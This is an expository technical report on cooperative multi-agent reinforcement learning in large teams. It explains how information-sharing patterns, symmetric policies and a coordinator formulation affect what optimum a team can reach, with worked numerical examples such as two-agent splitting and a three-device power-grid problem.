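# Reinforcement learning for large teams of agents with limited shared information: designing the algorithm and checking that it reaches the optimum

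## The task: many agents, one objective, partial information

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to act toward one shared objective. Typical applications are robot swarms, vehicle fleets, traffic signals and the appliances on a power grid, which can have hundreds or thousands of agents. Each agent usually observes only part of the system. The field combines team theory, which economists and control theorists have developed since the early 1960s, with single-agent reinforcement learning. Single-agent methods have firm guarantees, but when there are many agents with different information, those guarantees tend to fail or the computation becomes too large to carry out.

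### States, actions, costs and Q-learning

*New Concepts in Team Theory* (Arabneydi, 2016) gives a small example from electricity supply. A provider serves many users, each with a device whose *state* is either off or on. At every time step, each device gets one of three *actions*: switch off, switch on, or run freely. Each action has a price, and a penalty applies when the share of devices that are off strays from a target. The *cost* of the time step is the average price over all users plus this penalty. An action determines only the probabilities of the device's next state, so the same action can have different results.

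Costs keep arriving, and a *discount factor* β between 0 and 1 keeps their sum finite by giving a cost that lies t steps ahead the weight β^t. With β = 0.9, a cost ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same cost today. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions from what the agent knows. The aim is to find the policy with the lowest expected discounted cost,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t c_t\right].$$

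The *value function* of a policy gives this expected sum for each starting state. Much of the reinforcement learning literature equivalently maximises rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.

If the agent knew all the transition probabilities, it could compute the best policy. Reinforcement learning is for the case where it doesn't. The best-known method, Q-learning, keeps a table with one entry Q(x, u) for each state x and action u. The entry estimates the discounted cost of taking u now and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose the agent takes u in state x, pays c and lands in state x′. It then updates the entry:

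$$Q(x,u) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(x,u) + \alpha\left[c + \beta \min_{u'} Q(x',u')\right].$$

The term in brackets is a new estimate that combines one observed cost with the table's current value for the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves toward this estimate. For example, suppose the old entry is 5, the observed cost is 1, the best entry at the next state is 4, the discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. The new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the entry moves from 5 to 4.96.

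If the learning rates shrink suitably and the agent explores all states and actions enough, the table converges to the true values with probability one. Choosing the action with the smallest entry in each state is then optimal. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, add that the method works well when there are very few states and actions but deteriorates quickly as their number grows. The guarantee also assumes that the agent observes the state and that the environment's probabilities stay fixed. These assumptions, and the need for few states and actions, become problems in a team.

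### Teams and games

A *team* is a set of agents that share one objective but may hold different information. In the electricity example, the users form a team if every device's controller works to lower the same average cost. They play a *game* if each user cares only about their own bill. The usual solution of a game is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, but an equilibrium can still be bad for everyone.

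The literature on large populations makes the same distinction, using "mean-field game" for competing agents and "mean-field control" or "mean-field team" for cooperating ones. The calculations also differ. In the game, a typical user takes the load on the grid as given and responds to it. The solution is a load and a response that produces that same load when all users adopt it. In the team, whoever picks the common rule also accounts for how that rule changes the load.

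Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a team can be treated as one big agent, whose action is the list of everyone's actions, when a central planner controls it, but not when the agents learn independently. If several joint actions are equally good, a planner picks one, whereas independent agents may each pick their part of a different one. Each agent's environment also includes the other agents, so its probabilities can change as long as the others are still learning.

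### What each agent knows

The *information pattern* specifies what each agent knows when it acts (papers usually write "information structure"). Three patterns matter here.

- *Full sharing*: every agent knows the states and past actions of all agents. In the electricity example, every controller would receive every meter reading.
- *Distribution sharing*: each agent knows its own state and the *population distribution*, meaning the fraction of agents in each state. The provider would broadcast one number, the share of devices that are on, and each controller would combine it with its own reading.
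- *No sharing*: each agent knows only its own state, or only its own observations.

Full sharing permits the lowest cost, because an agent can always ignore extra information. Bayraktar, Bäuerle and Kara (2022), in *Finite Approximations for Mean Field Type Multi-Agent Control and Their Near Optimality*, use it as the reference point for simpler patterns, but note that collecting every agent's state is hard in a large population. Distribution sharing needs far less traffic and keeps individual states private. Arabneydi and Aghdam (2020), in *Deep Teams*, suggest that a base station in a cellular network could gather and transmit the distribution, and that a robot swarm could compute it by passing messages between neighbours. Distribution sharing still requires a connected network, however. *A Certainty Equivalence Result in Team-Optimal Control of Mean-Field Coupled Markov Chains* (2020)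 studies no sharing because such a network may be practically and economically infeasible for a very large number of agents.

### Why the number of agents matters

With full sharing, a planner who sees everything faces an ordinary single-agent problem, but a very large one. A hundred devices with two states each have 2^100 joint states, about 10^30. A computer that updated a billion table entries a second would need about forty trillion years to visit each joint state once. With three actions per device, there are also 3^100 joint actions, about 5 × 10^47, and Q-learning needs an entry for every combination of joint state and joint action.

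Neural networks can replace the table and save memory, but they don't remove the need to explore, and Carmona and Laurière warn that learning coordinated behaviour can still take a great deal of data as the number of agents grows. Using the population distribution in place of the joint state is more promising. For the same hundred devices, the share that are on can take only 101 values, compared with the 10^30 joint states. Whether a team can plan with only those values, and what it loses by doing so, depends on how alike the agents are and which policies they may use.

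Bayraktar and colleagues observe that agents may have to follow different rules to reach the optimum, which can make even a good joint policy hard to carry out in a large population.

### Hardness with as few as two agents

Partial information creates a difficulty that has nothing to do with large numbers. In 2002 Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding an optimal policy for a team whose members have different observations is NEXP-hard, even for two agents. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer could check a guessed solution in time exponential in the length of the problem's description. A problem is NEXP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in that class. (To get a yes-or-no problem out of an optimisation, one asks whether some policy reaches a stated value.)

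NEXP provably contains problems outside P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, so no algorithm can solve every such team problem in polynomial time. Unlike most statements about computational difficulty, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. If we also assume that NEXP is larger than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, then the worst cases take more than exponential time. The comparable problem for one agent with full observation is in P.

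The proof uses a puzzle about tiles. The environment picks two squares of a huge grid at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent must name a tile for its square without knowing the other's square. The team is penalized if the squares are the same and the tiles differ, or if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't fit together. The agents can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they agree in advance on a correct tiling of the whole grid. The grid's side length is written in binary, so a short problem description can specify an exponentially large grid. Finding a correct tiling of such a grid is a known NEXP-complete problem. The problem is hard because the agents must prepare one plan in which each agent's choice is consistent with the other's, whatever square the other might have seen.

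The theorem covers the worst case over a finite horizon, so special cases can be easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found classes of team problems ranging in complexity from NEXP to P. Letting the agents communicate can improve their performance, but it didn't change the worst-case complexity of any class they considered. Similarity between agents helps more. Arabneydi and Aghdam assume interchangeable agents, distribution sharing and a common rule within each group, and under those conditions the computation needed to find the best policy grows only polynomially with the number of agents. All these results are about planning with a known model, which a team that has to learn from samples doesn't start with.

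### Stopping short of the optimum

The *team optimum* is the best value that any joint policy can reach under a stated information pattern. It depends on that pattern because agents who know less may have a worse optimum. A *person-by-person optimum* is a joint policy that no single agent can improve by changing only its own rule. In a team, this is exactly a Nash equilibrium. Every policy that attains the team optimum is person-by-person optimal, but a person-by-person optimal policy can perform much worse than the team optimum.

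Arabneydi and Aghdam give a two-agent example with no states and no randomness. One agent chooses a number x₁ ≥ 0, the other chooses x₂ ≥ 0, and their shared cost is max(x₁, x₂). If both have chosen 3, an agent that lowers its number alone leaves the cost at 3, and one that raises its number increases the cost. So (3, 3) is person-by-person optimal, as is every other pair with x₁ = x₂. No unequal pair is, because the agent with the larger number can lower the cost. The only team optimum is (0, 0). Agents that take turns improving their own choice will stop at the first equal pair they reach.

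The cost in this example is convex, which normally rules out false optima, but it has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂. Roy Radner showed in 1962 that convexity does rule them out when the cost has no kinks. The theorem, as restated in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018), applies to static teams, where no agent's action affects what another observes. If the cost is convex and differentiable in the actions, then under some further technical conditions a policy at which every agent's own derivative is zero is a team optimum. When the cost is smooth, the agents' derivatives together form the whole gradient, so if no agent can improve alone to first order, no joint change can either.

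Most teams aren't static, and when one agent's action changes what another observes, the problem may no longer be convex. Hans Witsenhausen gave the standard counterexample in 1968, using linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, the components that control engineers consider easiest. Such problems have linear optimal rules when there is one controller, but Witsenhausen used two. Controller 1 sees a random number x₀, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and shifts it to x₁ at a cost of k² times the squared shift. Controller 2 sees x₁ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 and has to estimate x₁. The team's total cost is the cost of the shift plus the squared error of the estimate.

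Take the usual values σ = 5 and k = 0.2, let Controller 1 use a linear rule x₁ = αx₀, and let Controller 2 respond as well as possible. By the author's own calculation, the expected cost is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 + \frac{25\alpha^2}{1+25\alpha^2}.$$

This comes to 0.96 at both α ≈ 0.04 and α ≈ 0.96, but 1.11 at the midpoint, α = 0.5. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so this one isn't convex. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, derive the two separate minima in closed form and prove that a nonlinear policy with only two target points beats both. In one such policy, Controller 1 pushes x₀ to +5 or −5, whichever has the same sign as x₀. The push adds to the cost, but it lets Controller 2 almost always tell which target was chosen, and the total cost drops to about 0.40 (again the author's calculation).

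Arabneydi's 2016 slides list the problem as open after 48 years. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, have since found exactly where linear rules stop being optimal. For σ = 5, their formula puts the threshold at k ≈ 1.98. The classical case, k = 0.2, is well below that, so its optimal rule is nonlinear. They also prove that, below the threshold, no optimal rule for Controller 1 belongs to any "tame" family with finitely many parameters. This should mean that a neural network of fixed size with the usual activation functions can't represent the optimum exactly, though it may still come very close in cost.

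### More training and more agents

"The method converges" can mean two things for a large team. One is that, with the number of agents fixed, the learned policy settles as the algorithm processes more data. That policy need not be optimal. In the example above, agents stuck at (3, 3) have converged, but their *optimality gap*, the difference in value between the learned policy and the optimum, is 3.

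The other is convergence as the number of agents grows. Many methods solve an *infinite-population model*, in which no single agent affects the distribution, and then apply the solution to a finite team. The question is how quickly the resulting loss shrinks. Arabneydi and Aghdam show that, under mild conditions, a team of n agents that share nothing loses at most an amount proportional to 1/√n compared with the best common rule under distribution sharing. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 cuts this bound by a factor of ten, but it does not make the training more accurate.

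Carmona and Laurière separate the total error into three parts. The population error comes from replacing the finite team with an infinite one, and it shrinks with more agents. The learning error comes from imperfect training, and it shrinks with more training. The discretisation error comes from replacing a continuous range of distributions with a finite grid, and it shrinks only with a finer grid. Other approximations can add their own errors. *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control* (Bayraktar and Kara, 2024) fits a linear model to the costs and dynamics, and its bound contains a term for the mismatch between that model and the true one. If the true system isn't linear in the chosen features, that term remains regardless of the amount of training or the number of agents.

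## Choosing what the agents share and which optimum to measure against

The optimum depends on both the information pattern and the set of policies the team may use. Even with two agents and two states, a policy that is optimal for one combination of these can be far from optimal for another.

### The three patterns as formulas

Suppose a team has N agents with the same possible states and actions. At time t, agent i is in state $x_t^i$ and takes action $u_t^i$. The population distribution is the list of fractions

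$$\mu_t(x) = \frac{\text{number of agents in state } x \text{ at time } t}{N}.$$

In the model of Bayraktar and Kara, an agent's next state depends on its own state and action, on the distribution $\mu_t$, and on a random disturbance that is independent of every other agent's. The cost of a time step is the average of $c(x_t^i, u_t^i, \mu_t)$ over agents. Agents therefore affect each other only through $\mu_t$, and swapping any two leaves the problem unchanged.

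Each information pattern is a list of the variables that agent i may use when it chooses $u_t^i$.

- Full sharing: $\{x_s^j \text{ for } s \le t,\ u_s^j \text{ for } s < t,\ \text{for all agents } j\}$.
- Distribution sharing: $\{x_s^i \text{ and } \mu_s \text{ for } s \le t,\ u_s^i \text{ for } s < t\}$.
- No sharing: $\{x_s^i \text{ for } s \le t,\ u_s^i \text{ for } s < t\}$. If the agent can't see its own state, its observations take the place of the states.

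Each list contains, or lets the agent compute, everything on the list below it, so the lowest cost J* that any joint policy can reach satisfies

$$J^*_{\text{full}} \le J^*_{\text{distribution}} \le J^*_{\text{none}}.$$

The designer must also choose whether to let each agent have its own rule or to require a *symmetric policy*, in which all agents use the same rule. Requiring symmetry rules out some policies, so it can raise the lowest reachable cost under any of the three patterns. "Optimal" therefore has no definite meaning until an author names both the pattern and the allowed policies.

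The usual benchmark is the optimum when agents share all their information and each can follow its own rule. If a policy comes within 1% of that optimum, it is at least as close to every other optimum. A large gap is harder to interpret, because training may have gone badly or the agents may lack information that training cannot supply.

The lists contain whole histories, but agents often need much less. Under full sharing, the current joint state is enough, as it would be for a single planner. For distribution sharing, *Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing* (Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel, 2024) similarly proves that, under symmetric policies, an agent's current state and action, together with the current distribution, determine the probabilities of its next state and of the next distribution. This can fail if the agents use different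 rules, because it then matters which agents are in which state. With no sharing, old observations can be useful even under a common rule, because an agent's transitions depend on the distribution, so its past is weak evidence about what the others are doing.

*Team Optimal Control of Coupled Subsystems with Mean-Field Sharing* (2020) divides an agent's information under distribution sharing into a common part, the history of distributions, and a local part, the agent's current state. Only the local part differs between agents, so two agents in the same state that follow the same rule choose their actions with the same probabilities. This is a problem if they should act differently.

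### Two agents that should separate

Bayraktar and Kara show the problem with an example from their earlier *Infinite Horizon Average Cost Optimality Criteria for Mean-Field Control* (2023). There are two agents and two states, 0 and 1. An agent's action is simply its next state. The cost is the distance between the population distribution and an even split,

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\left|\mu(0)-\tfrac12\right| + \left|\mu(1)-\tfrac12\right|\right),$$

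which is 0.5 when the agents are in the same state and 0 when they are apart. Both start in state 0, so the team pays 0.5 at time 0 whatever it does. Bayraktar and Kara use the example to show that symmetric policies fall short of the optimum. The total costs below are the author's own calculations, with a discount factor of 0.9.

With full sharing and individual rules, agent 1 goes to state 0, agent 2 goes to state 1, and they stay there. The total cost is 0.5, and no policy under any pattern can do better.

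Now suppose both agents must use the same rule and have distribution sharing. As long as they are together, they have seen exactly the same things, so the rule gives both the same probabilities. (A deterministic rule would keep them together forever.) If each goes to state 1 with probability p, they separate with probability 2p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. Once apart, each agent sees an even split and stays where it is. Let V be the expected total cost when the agents are together. They pay 0.5 now, and with probability 1/2 they face the same situation one step later:

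$$V = 0.5 + 0.9 \times \tfrac12 V, \qquad V = \frac{0.5}{1-0.45} \approx 0.909.$$

With no sharing, the agents can't tell when they have separated. They start in the same state, use the same rule and randomise independently, so at any later time their states are two independent draws from one distribution. Two such draws coincide with probability at least 1/2, which makes the expected cost of every step after the start at least 0.25. Tossing a fair coin at each step achieves exactly that:

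$$0.5 + 0.25\,(0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 0.5 + 0.25 \times 9 = 2.75.$$

Memory doesn't help, because the argument covers rules that use the agent's whole past. If the agents instead toss a coin once and then stay put, their total cost is 0.5 or 5 with equal probability, so the mean is still 2.75. A shared coin doesn't help either, because the bound of 1/2 applies to each outcome of the toss separately.

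In the final case, the agents still share nothing, but they agree on roles before they start. Agent 1 always chooses 0 and agent 2 always chooses 1. Neither has to observe anything, and the total cost is 0.5 again.

| Pattern | Each agent may have its own rule | Both agents use the same randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | 0.5 | 0.909 |
| Distribution sharing | 0.5 | 0.909 |
| No sharing | 0.5 | 2.75 |

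The entry for full sharing with a common rule is also 0.909 because, with two agents, each can work out the other's state from its own state and the distribution.

In this problem, seeing the distribution saves about 1.84 if the agents share a rule, but nothing if they have individual rules. Agreeing on individual rules once, before the start, can thus replace a message at every step. If an experiment compares separate networks for each agent without communication to a single shared network with communication, the difference in scores therefore doesn't measure the value of communication.

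### What roles can't replace

Roles work so well here because nothing unexpected happens after the start. In a variation of the example, an attempt to switch states fails with probability 0.8, while staying always succeeds. (This variation and the next are the author's own.) When the agents are together, both should now try to switch, because exactly one succeeds with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, compared with 0.2 if only one tries. Once they are apart, both should stay. The total cost is 0.5/(1 − 0.9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.29, which is the optimum under full sharing. Distribution sharing is enough to reach it, and both agents can use the same rule.

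Without sharing, no assignment of roles can match this. An agent still in state 0 after its first attempt should try again if the other agent is also there and stay if the other has left, but it can't tell which is the case. If agent 1 stays in state 0 and agent 2 keeps trying to leave, the cost is 0.5/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.79. So this problem requires shared information but not roles, the opposite of the original problem.

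Some problems require both, and then distribution sharing can fall short of full sharing even with individual rules. Suppose one of three machines is running and two are idle, with each machine equally likely to be the running one. The team succeeds if exactly one idle machine starts. Under full sharing, the team can always succeed by having the idle machine with the lowest number start. Under distribution sharing, an idle machine knows that one other machine is idle, but not which. If machine 1 starts whenever it is idle and the other two always wait, the team fails only when machine 1 is already running, so it succeeds two times in three. No individual rules do better, with or without randomisation, because three fixed answers of "start" or "wait" can differ in at most two of the three pairs. With a common rule, the best success rate is 1/2.

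In this example, a planner can work out from the distribution that the team should start one of the two idle machines, but not which one. Bayraktar and Kara call this problem the "curse of coordination".

### When a common rule is enough

In a very large team, it often doesn't matter which agents do what. If half the agents should go to each of two states, each agent can toss a coin and the fractions will be nearly right. Sanjari and colleagues proved a version of this for teams of identical agents. Earlier work had usually required all agents in the infinite-population model to follow the same rule, which left open whether individual rules could do better. Sanjari and colleagues allow every policy possible under full sharing, including individual rules and randomisation coordinated between agents.

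The analysis assumes that the sets of states and actions are compact (any finite set is), that costs and dynamics are continuous, and that the agents' initial states and disturbances are independent. Under these conditions, the infinite-population model has an optimal policy in which all agents use the same rule and each randomises independently. The rule needs only distribution sharing. The policy is optimal even among policies that use full sharing, so giving agents different rules or letting them know each other's states would not lower the cost. If a finite team adopts this policy, the gap between its cost and its own full-sharing optimum goes to zero as the number of agents grows.

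The proof starts from an optimal full-sharing policy for N agents, which may give every agent a different rule. Because the agents are identical, reassigning the rules among them doesn't change the total cost. Sanjari and colleagues average over all possible assignments. The averaged policy has the same total cost, and it makes the joint distribution of states and actions *exchangeable*, meaning that relabeling the agents doesn't change it. In the splitting example, the agents would shuffle two slips of paper, marked 0 and 1, and each would draw one and go to the state on it. Neither agent has a fixed role any more, but the total cost is still 0.5.

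Exchangeable is weaker than independent. If one agent draws 0, the other must have drawn 1, and two agents who toss separate coins can't reproduce that. This is where the size of the team comes in. Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent, identically distributed ones: first chance picks a distribution, and then every member of the sequence draws from it independently. The theorem is false for finite sequences, as the two slips show. But Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved that it's nearly true for a small group taken from a large exchangeable collection. For any k agents out of N, the joint distribution is within

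$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2N}$$

of such a mixture in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions can give to the same event. The bound comes from comparing draws without replacement, as with the slips, to draws with replacement. The two differ only if the same slip would come up twice. For two agents out of two, the bound is 0.5, and the slips reach it exactly. For two agents out of 100, it is 0.01. With 50 slips marked 0 and 50 marked 1, two given agents go to different states with probability 50/99 ≈ 0.505, compared with 0.5 for separate coins.

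The bound is uninformative for the whole team, since it exceeds 1 when k = N and N is at least 4. Sanjari and colleagues instead use a result by David Aldous: if the joint behaviour of every fixed group of agents converges as N grows, then so does the population distribution. This is enough because the cost depends on individual agents only through the distribution of states and actions. By compactness, there is a sequence of ever larger teams whose optimal exchangeable policies converge. The limit is infinitely exchangeable, so de Finetti's theorem applies to it, and each agent's behaviour depends only on its own state and on distributions that all agents have in common. Continuity then ensures that the costs along the sequence converge to the cost of the limit. The limiting policy is at most a random choice among common rules, and the team can drop the randomization because at least one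 of the rules has a cost no higher than their average.

None of this guarantees that a common rule is optimal in a finite team. Sanjari and colleagues give a counterexample, a version of the splitting problem with two time steps, squared distances and no discounting. The cost is 0.5 with different roles and 0.75 with the best common rule. They explain that individual rules can produce some combinations of states and actions with certainty, such as "of the two agents in state 1, one leaves and one stays". Agents that share a rule and randomize independently can produce these combinations only by chance.

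The theorem also doesn't specify how many agents are enough. Sanjari and colleagues divide the finite team's error into two parts. The first comes from random fluctuation under a common rule and typically shrinks like 1/√N if costs and dynamics change smoothly enough with the distribution. The second comes from replacing the optimal exchangeable policy with a mixture of independent ones, and they leave its rate to future work. Arabneydi and Aghdam prove a 1/√n bound for teams with no sharing, but it doesn't supply this missing rate because their benchmark is the best common rule under distribution sharing. In the two-agent splitting example, that benchmark is 0.909, while the full-sharing optimum is 0.5.

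### Teams with several kinds of agent

Real teams rarely consist of identical agents. A power grid may have water heaters, batteries and car chargers, each with different states and actions. In *Team Optimal Control of Coupled Major-Minor Subsystems with Mean-Field Sharing*, Arabneydi and Mahajan (2020) already allowed several types of agent under distribution sharing, along with one "major" agent that directly influences all the others. They derived a dynamic program, which calculates the optimal strategies step by step.

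*Mean-Field Systems with Heterogeneous Subteams* (Braun, Sanjari and colleagues, 2026) extends the optimality theorem itself to any fixed number of kinds of agent. Each kind has its own states, actions, dynamics and cost function, and the agents within a kind are identical. Under distribution sharing, each agent observes its own state and a separate distribution for every kind. A battery's controller, for example, would receive both the fraction of heaters that are on and the fraction of batteries that are full, which a single pooled distribution would not separate. The team's cost is the sum of the average costs within the kinds, so a kind with few members counts as much as one with many.

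In the infinite-population model, the optimal policy then has one rule per kind, with all agents randomising independently. As before, it is optimal among all policies that full sharing allows, and it becomes nearly optimal in finite teams as they grow, though no rate is stated. The proof relabels agents only within their own kind, since a battery can't use a heater's rule.

Every kind must keep a positive share of the population as the team grows. The bound that Braun and colleagues derive shows why. If we pick $k_j$ agents from each kind j, which has $N_j$ members, the distance to a mixture of independent rules is at most

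$$1 - \prod_j \left(1 - \frac{k_j(k_j-1)}{2N_j}\right).$$

For two agents from a kind with 100 members and two from a kind with 10, this comes to 1 − 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.11, nearly all of it due to the smaller kind. If a team has ten batteries, adding heaters doesn't reduce the batteries' part. A single control station's share of the population would shrink toward zero as the team grows, so the theorem doesn't cover Arabneydi and Mahajan's major agent.

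A designer can also create kinds on purpose. If we call the two agents in the splitting example kind A and kind B, "one rule per kind" lets them take different roles, and the cost falls from 0.909 to 0.5. In a larger team of identical agents, giving each agent a fixed label also allows different roles. The labels require no communication once the team is running, but the learner has to train more than one rule.

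### What each pattern costs to run

In the earlier example, a provider has 100 devices that are each on or off. For full sharing, the provider must collect 100 bits at every time step and send all of them to every device. (It needn't send past actions, because the current joint state is enough.) Each device's rule must also cover all 2^100 joint states.

With distribution sharing, the provider still has to collect the reports, but for 100 devices the broadcast shrinks to 7 bits. For 10,000 devices, it takes 14 bits, compared with 10,000 under full sharing. The rule also shrinks. With 100 devices, a common rule has to cover only 2 × 101 = 202 combinations of own state and distribution.

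A large team can lose little by sharing nothing while it runs. Bayraktar and Kara point out that, without *common noise* (randomness that hits all agents at once), the distribution in the infinite-population model evolves deterministically. Agents who know the dynamics, the initial distribution and the common policy can therefore calculate every later distribution without observing it. In the finite-team policies of Braun and colleagues, agents insert these precalculated distributions into their rules, and the result is still nearly optimal compared with full sharing when the team is large enough. The calculation requires an accurate model, so a team that is still learning the dynamics can't make it. If there is common noise, such as a heatwave that changes every household's demand at once, the precalculated distribution will be wrong and no agent will have the data to correct it.

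The agents also have to agree on which policy to follow, even if there are infinitely many of them. Bayraktar and Kara give an example in which the cost is zero if the population is evenly split between two states, and also zero if everyone is in state 0. There are two optimal policies, one where all agents toss fair coins and one where all go to state 0. Suppose the population starts evenly split and each agent picks one of the two policies at random. From then on, a quarter of the population is in state 1, which is a distance of 0.25 from an even split. With discount factor β, the total cost is

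$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \beta^t \times 0.25 = \frac{\beta}{4(1-\beta)},$$

or 2.25 at β = 0.9. (This is the author's own sum; the formula printed in the paper, β/(1 − 4β), is a slip and would make the cost negative.) Every agent is following a policy that would be optimal if all the others followed it too. One message before the start, naming the policy, brings the cost down to zero. If the optimal policy is unique, the agents don't need even that message.

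## Turning the team into a single decision problem

Under distribution sharing, two agents that follow a common rule differ only in their states. We can therefore replace the team with one imaginary planner, the *coordinator*, and use single-agent methods to look for the best common rule.

### The coordinator

Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis developed the idea in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) for teams whose members have some information in common. Their coordinator knows only this common information. It gives each agent a map from private information to actions, rather than a specific action, because the right action may depend on something only the agent knows.

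*Team Optimal Control of Coupled Subsystems with Mean-Field Sharing* applies this to distribution sharing. At each step, the coordinator sees the population distribution d and announces one *local rule* γ for everyone, such as "if you are on, switch off; if you are off, run freely". Agent i looks up its own state and takes the action

$$u^i = \gamma(x^i).$$

The coordinator's problem has the same optimum as the team's original problem. Once d is known, any common policy reduces to a map from an agent's own state to an action, and the coordinator could have announced that map. Conversely, the agents can carry out any map the coordinator announces.

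In practice, nobody has to play the coordinator, because every agent sees d and any agent that knows the model can compute the announcement itself. If several rules are equally good, the agents must all break ties in the same fixed way, such as by taking the first rule in a numbered list.

### Why the distribution is a sufficient state

The coordinator doesn't know which agent is in which state. In the general method, it would keep a probability for every possible joint state, which means 2^100 numbers for a hundred on-off devices. Symmetry makes this unnecessary. If the initial states are drawn independently from one distribution, all arrangements with the same d are equally likely at the start, and they stay equally likely because all agents follow the same rule. For example, when two of three devices are on, each of the three possible pairs has probability 1/3, whatever happened before.

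Arabneydi and Aghdam show that the agents' initial states can follow any probability distribution if the cost depends only on how many agents are in each state and take each action. The number of agents in each state and the common rule then determine the expected cost and the probabilities of how many agents will be in each state at the next step.

This works only because the coordinator chooses rules rather than actions. Suppose each agent can either flip its state or keep it. One of two agents is in state 0 and the other is in state 1, and the coordinator orders only agent 1 to flip. If agent 1 was in state 0, both agents end up in state 1; otherwise both end up in state 0. The distribution and the joint action are the same in both cases, but the next distribution is different. A rule such as "flip if you are in state 0" makes the next distribution certain, because both agents always end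 up in state 1.

### The Bellman equation over distributions

Let V(d) be the lowest expected discounted cost that a common rule can achieve from distribution d. It satisfies

$$V(d) = \min_{\gamma}\left[\bar c(d,\gamma) + \beta \sum_{d'} P(d' \mid d,\gamma)\, V(d')\right],$$

where $\bar c(d,\gamma)$ is the expected cost of the current step. This is the usual single-agent Bellman equation, with the distribution as the state and the local rule as the action. If ψ(d) is a rule that attains the minimum, agent i takes the action $\psi(d)(x^i)$.

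Because β is below 1, the equation has exactly one bounded solution. We can find it by starting from any guess and repeatedly substituting the latest guess into the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest possible error by β, so with β = 0.9, 44 passes reduce it by a factor of 100. Q-learning can estimate the same solution from samples when the model is unknown.

*Reinforcement Learning in Deep Structured Teams* (Arabneydi, Roudneshin and Aghdam, 2020) gives the equation in a form that allows randomised rules, where γ(x) is a list of action probabilities. There are infinitely many randomised rules, so a program has to use a grid or a family with a few parameters. Excluding randomised rules raises the total cost from 0.909 to 5 in the two-agent splitting example.

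### How the distribution moves in a finite team

To use the equation, we need the probabilities P(d′ | d, γ). Suppose that, under rule γ and distribution d, an agent in state x moves to state y with probability $p_{xy}$. There are n·d(x) agents in state x, and if they move independently, the number that go to y has a binomial distribution. The total number in y at the next step is the sum of these numbers over all starting states. Its distribution is the convolution (written ∗) of the binomials:

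$$n\,d'(y) \sim \text{Bin}\big(n\,d(x_1),\,p_{x_1y}\big) * \cdots * \text{Bin}\big(n\,d(x_k),\,p_{x_ky}\big).$$

Arabneydi and Aghdam call this the "deep Chapman-Kolmogorov equation", after the standard formula for the transitions of a Markov chain.

This example uses the power-grid parameters in *Team Optimal Control of Coupled Subsystems with Mean-Field Sharing*, but with three devices instead of a hundred. The three-device calculations are original to this report. Each device has two states, called off and on here. A device that runs freely is off at the next step with probability 0.25 if it is off now, and 0.375 if it is on. A command to switch off works with probability 0.8, and otherwise the device behaves as if it were running freely. A device that is on and receives the command is therefore off at the next step with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.875.

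Suppose one device is off and two are on, and the rule is "if on, switch off; if off, run freely". The off device contributes Bin(1, 0.25) and the other two contribute Bin(2, 0.875), which gives 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.016, 0.219 and 0.766. The probability that exactly two devices are off next is then

$$0.75 \times 0.766 + 0.25 \times 0.219 \approx 0.629.$$

The probabilities of zero, one and three are 0.012, 0.168 and 0.191.

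With two states, the number of devices that are off determines the whole distribution. With three or more, the convolution gives a separate distribution for the count in each state, and those counts aren't independent. For example, if two agents each go to one of three states with equal probability, the chance of one in the first, one in the second and none in the third is 2/9 ≈ 0.22, but multiplying the three separate probabilities would give 0.09. The Bellman equation needs the joint probability, which Subramanian, Seraj and Mahajan obtain in *Reinforcement Learning for Mean-field Teams* by adding the probabilities of all joint next states that produce d′.

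Arabneydi and Aghdam also give a shorter update, which calculates d′ from d and the fraction of agents that receive each value of the random disturbance. It appears in their Bellman equation, but it gives only the average of d′ over the possible assignments of disturbances to agents. Suppose one of two devices is on, and exactly one receives a disturbance that flips its state. Both devices end up in the same state, but the shorter update gives one on and one off. Implementations for finite teams should use the binomial law (or its joint version) instead.

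### Three devices, solved

In the same grid model, telling a device to switch off carries a penalty of 0.1, telling it to switch on carries a penalty of 0.2, and letting it run freely carries none. These penalties are averaged over the devices. The target is to have 70% of devices off, and the penalty for missing it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they are equal. With three devices, this second penalty is 1.204, 0.285, 0.003 or 0.357 when zero, one, two or three are off. The discount factor is 0.9.

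There are four distributions and nine deterministic rules, so the whole problem has 36 combinations. Solving the Bellman equation gives the following rules.

| Devices off now | Best deterministic rule | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tell every device to switch off | 3.80 |
| 1 | If on, switch off; if off, run freely | 2.67 |
| 2 | Tell every device to stay as it is | 2.41 |
| 3 | Tell every device to stay off | 2.93 |

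A device that is off runs freely in the second row but gets a command to stay off in the third. The device needs the distribution to tell these situations apart.

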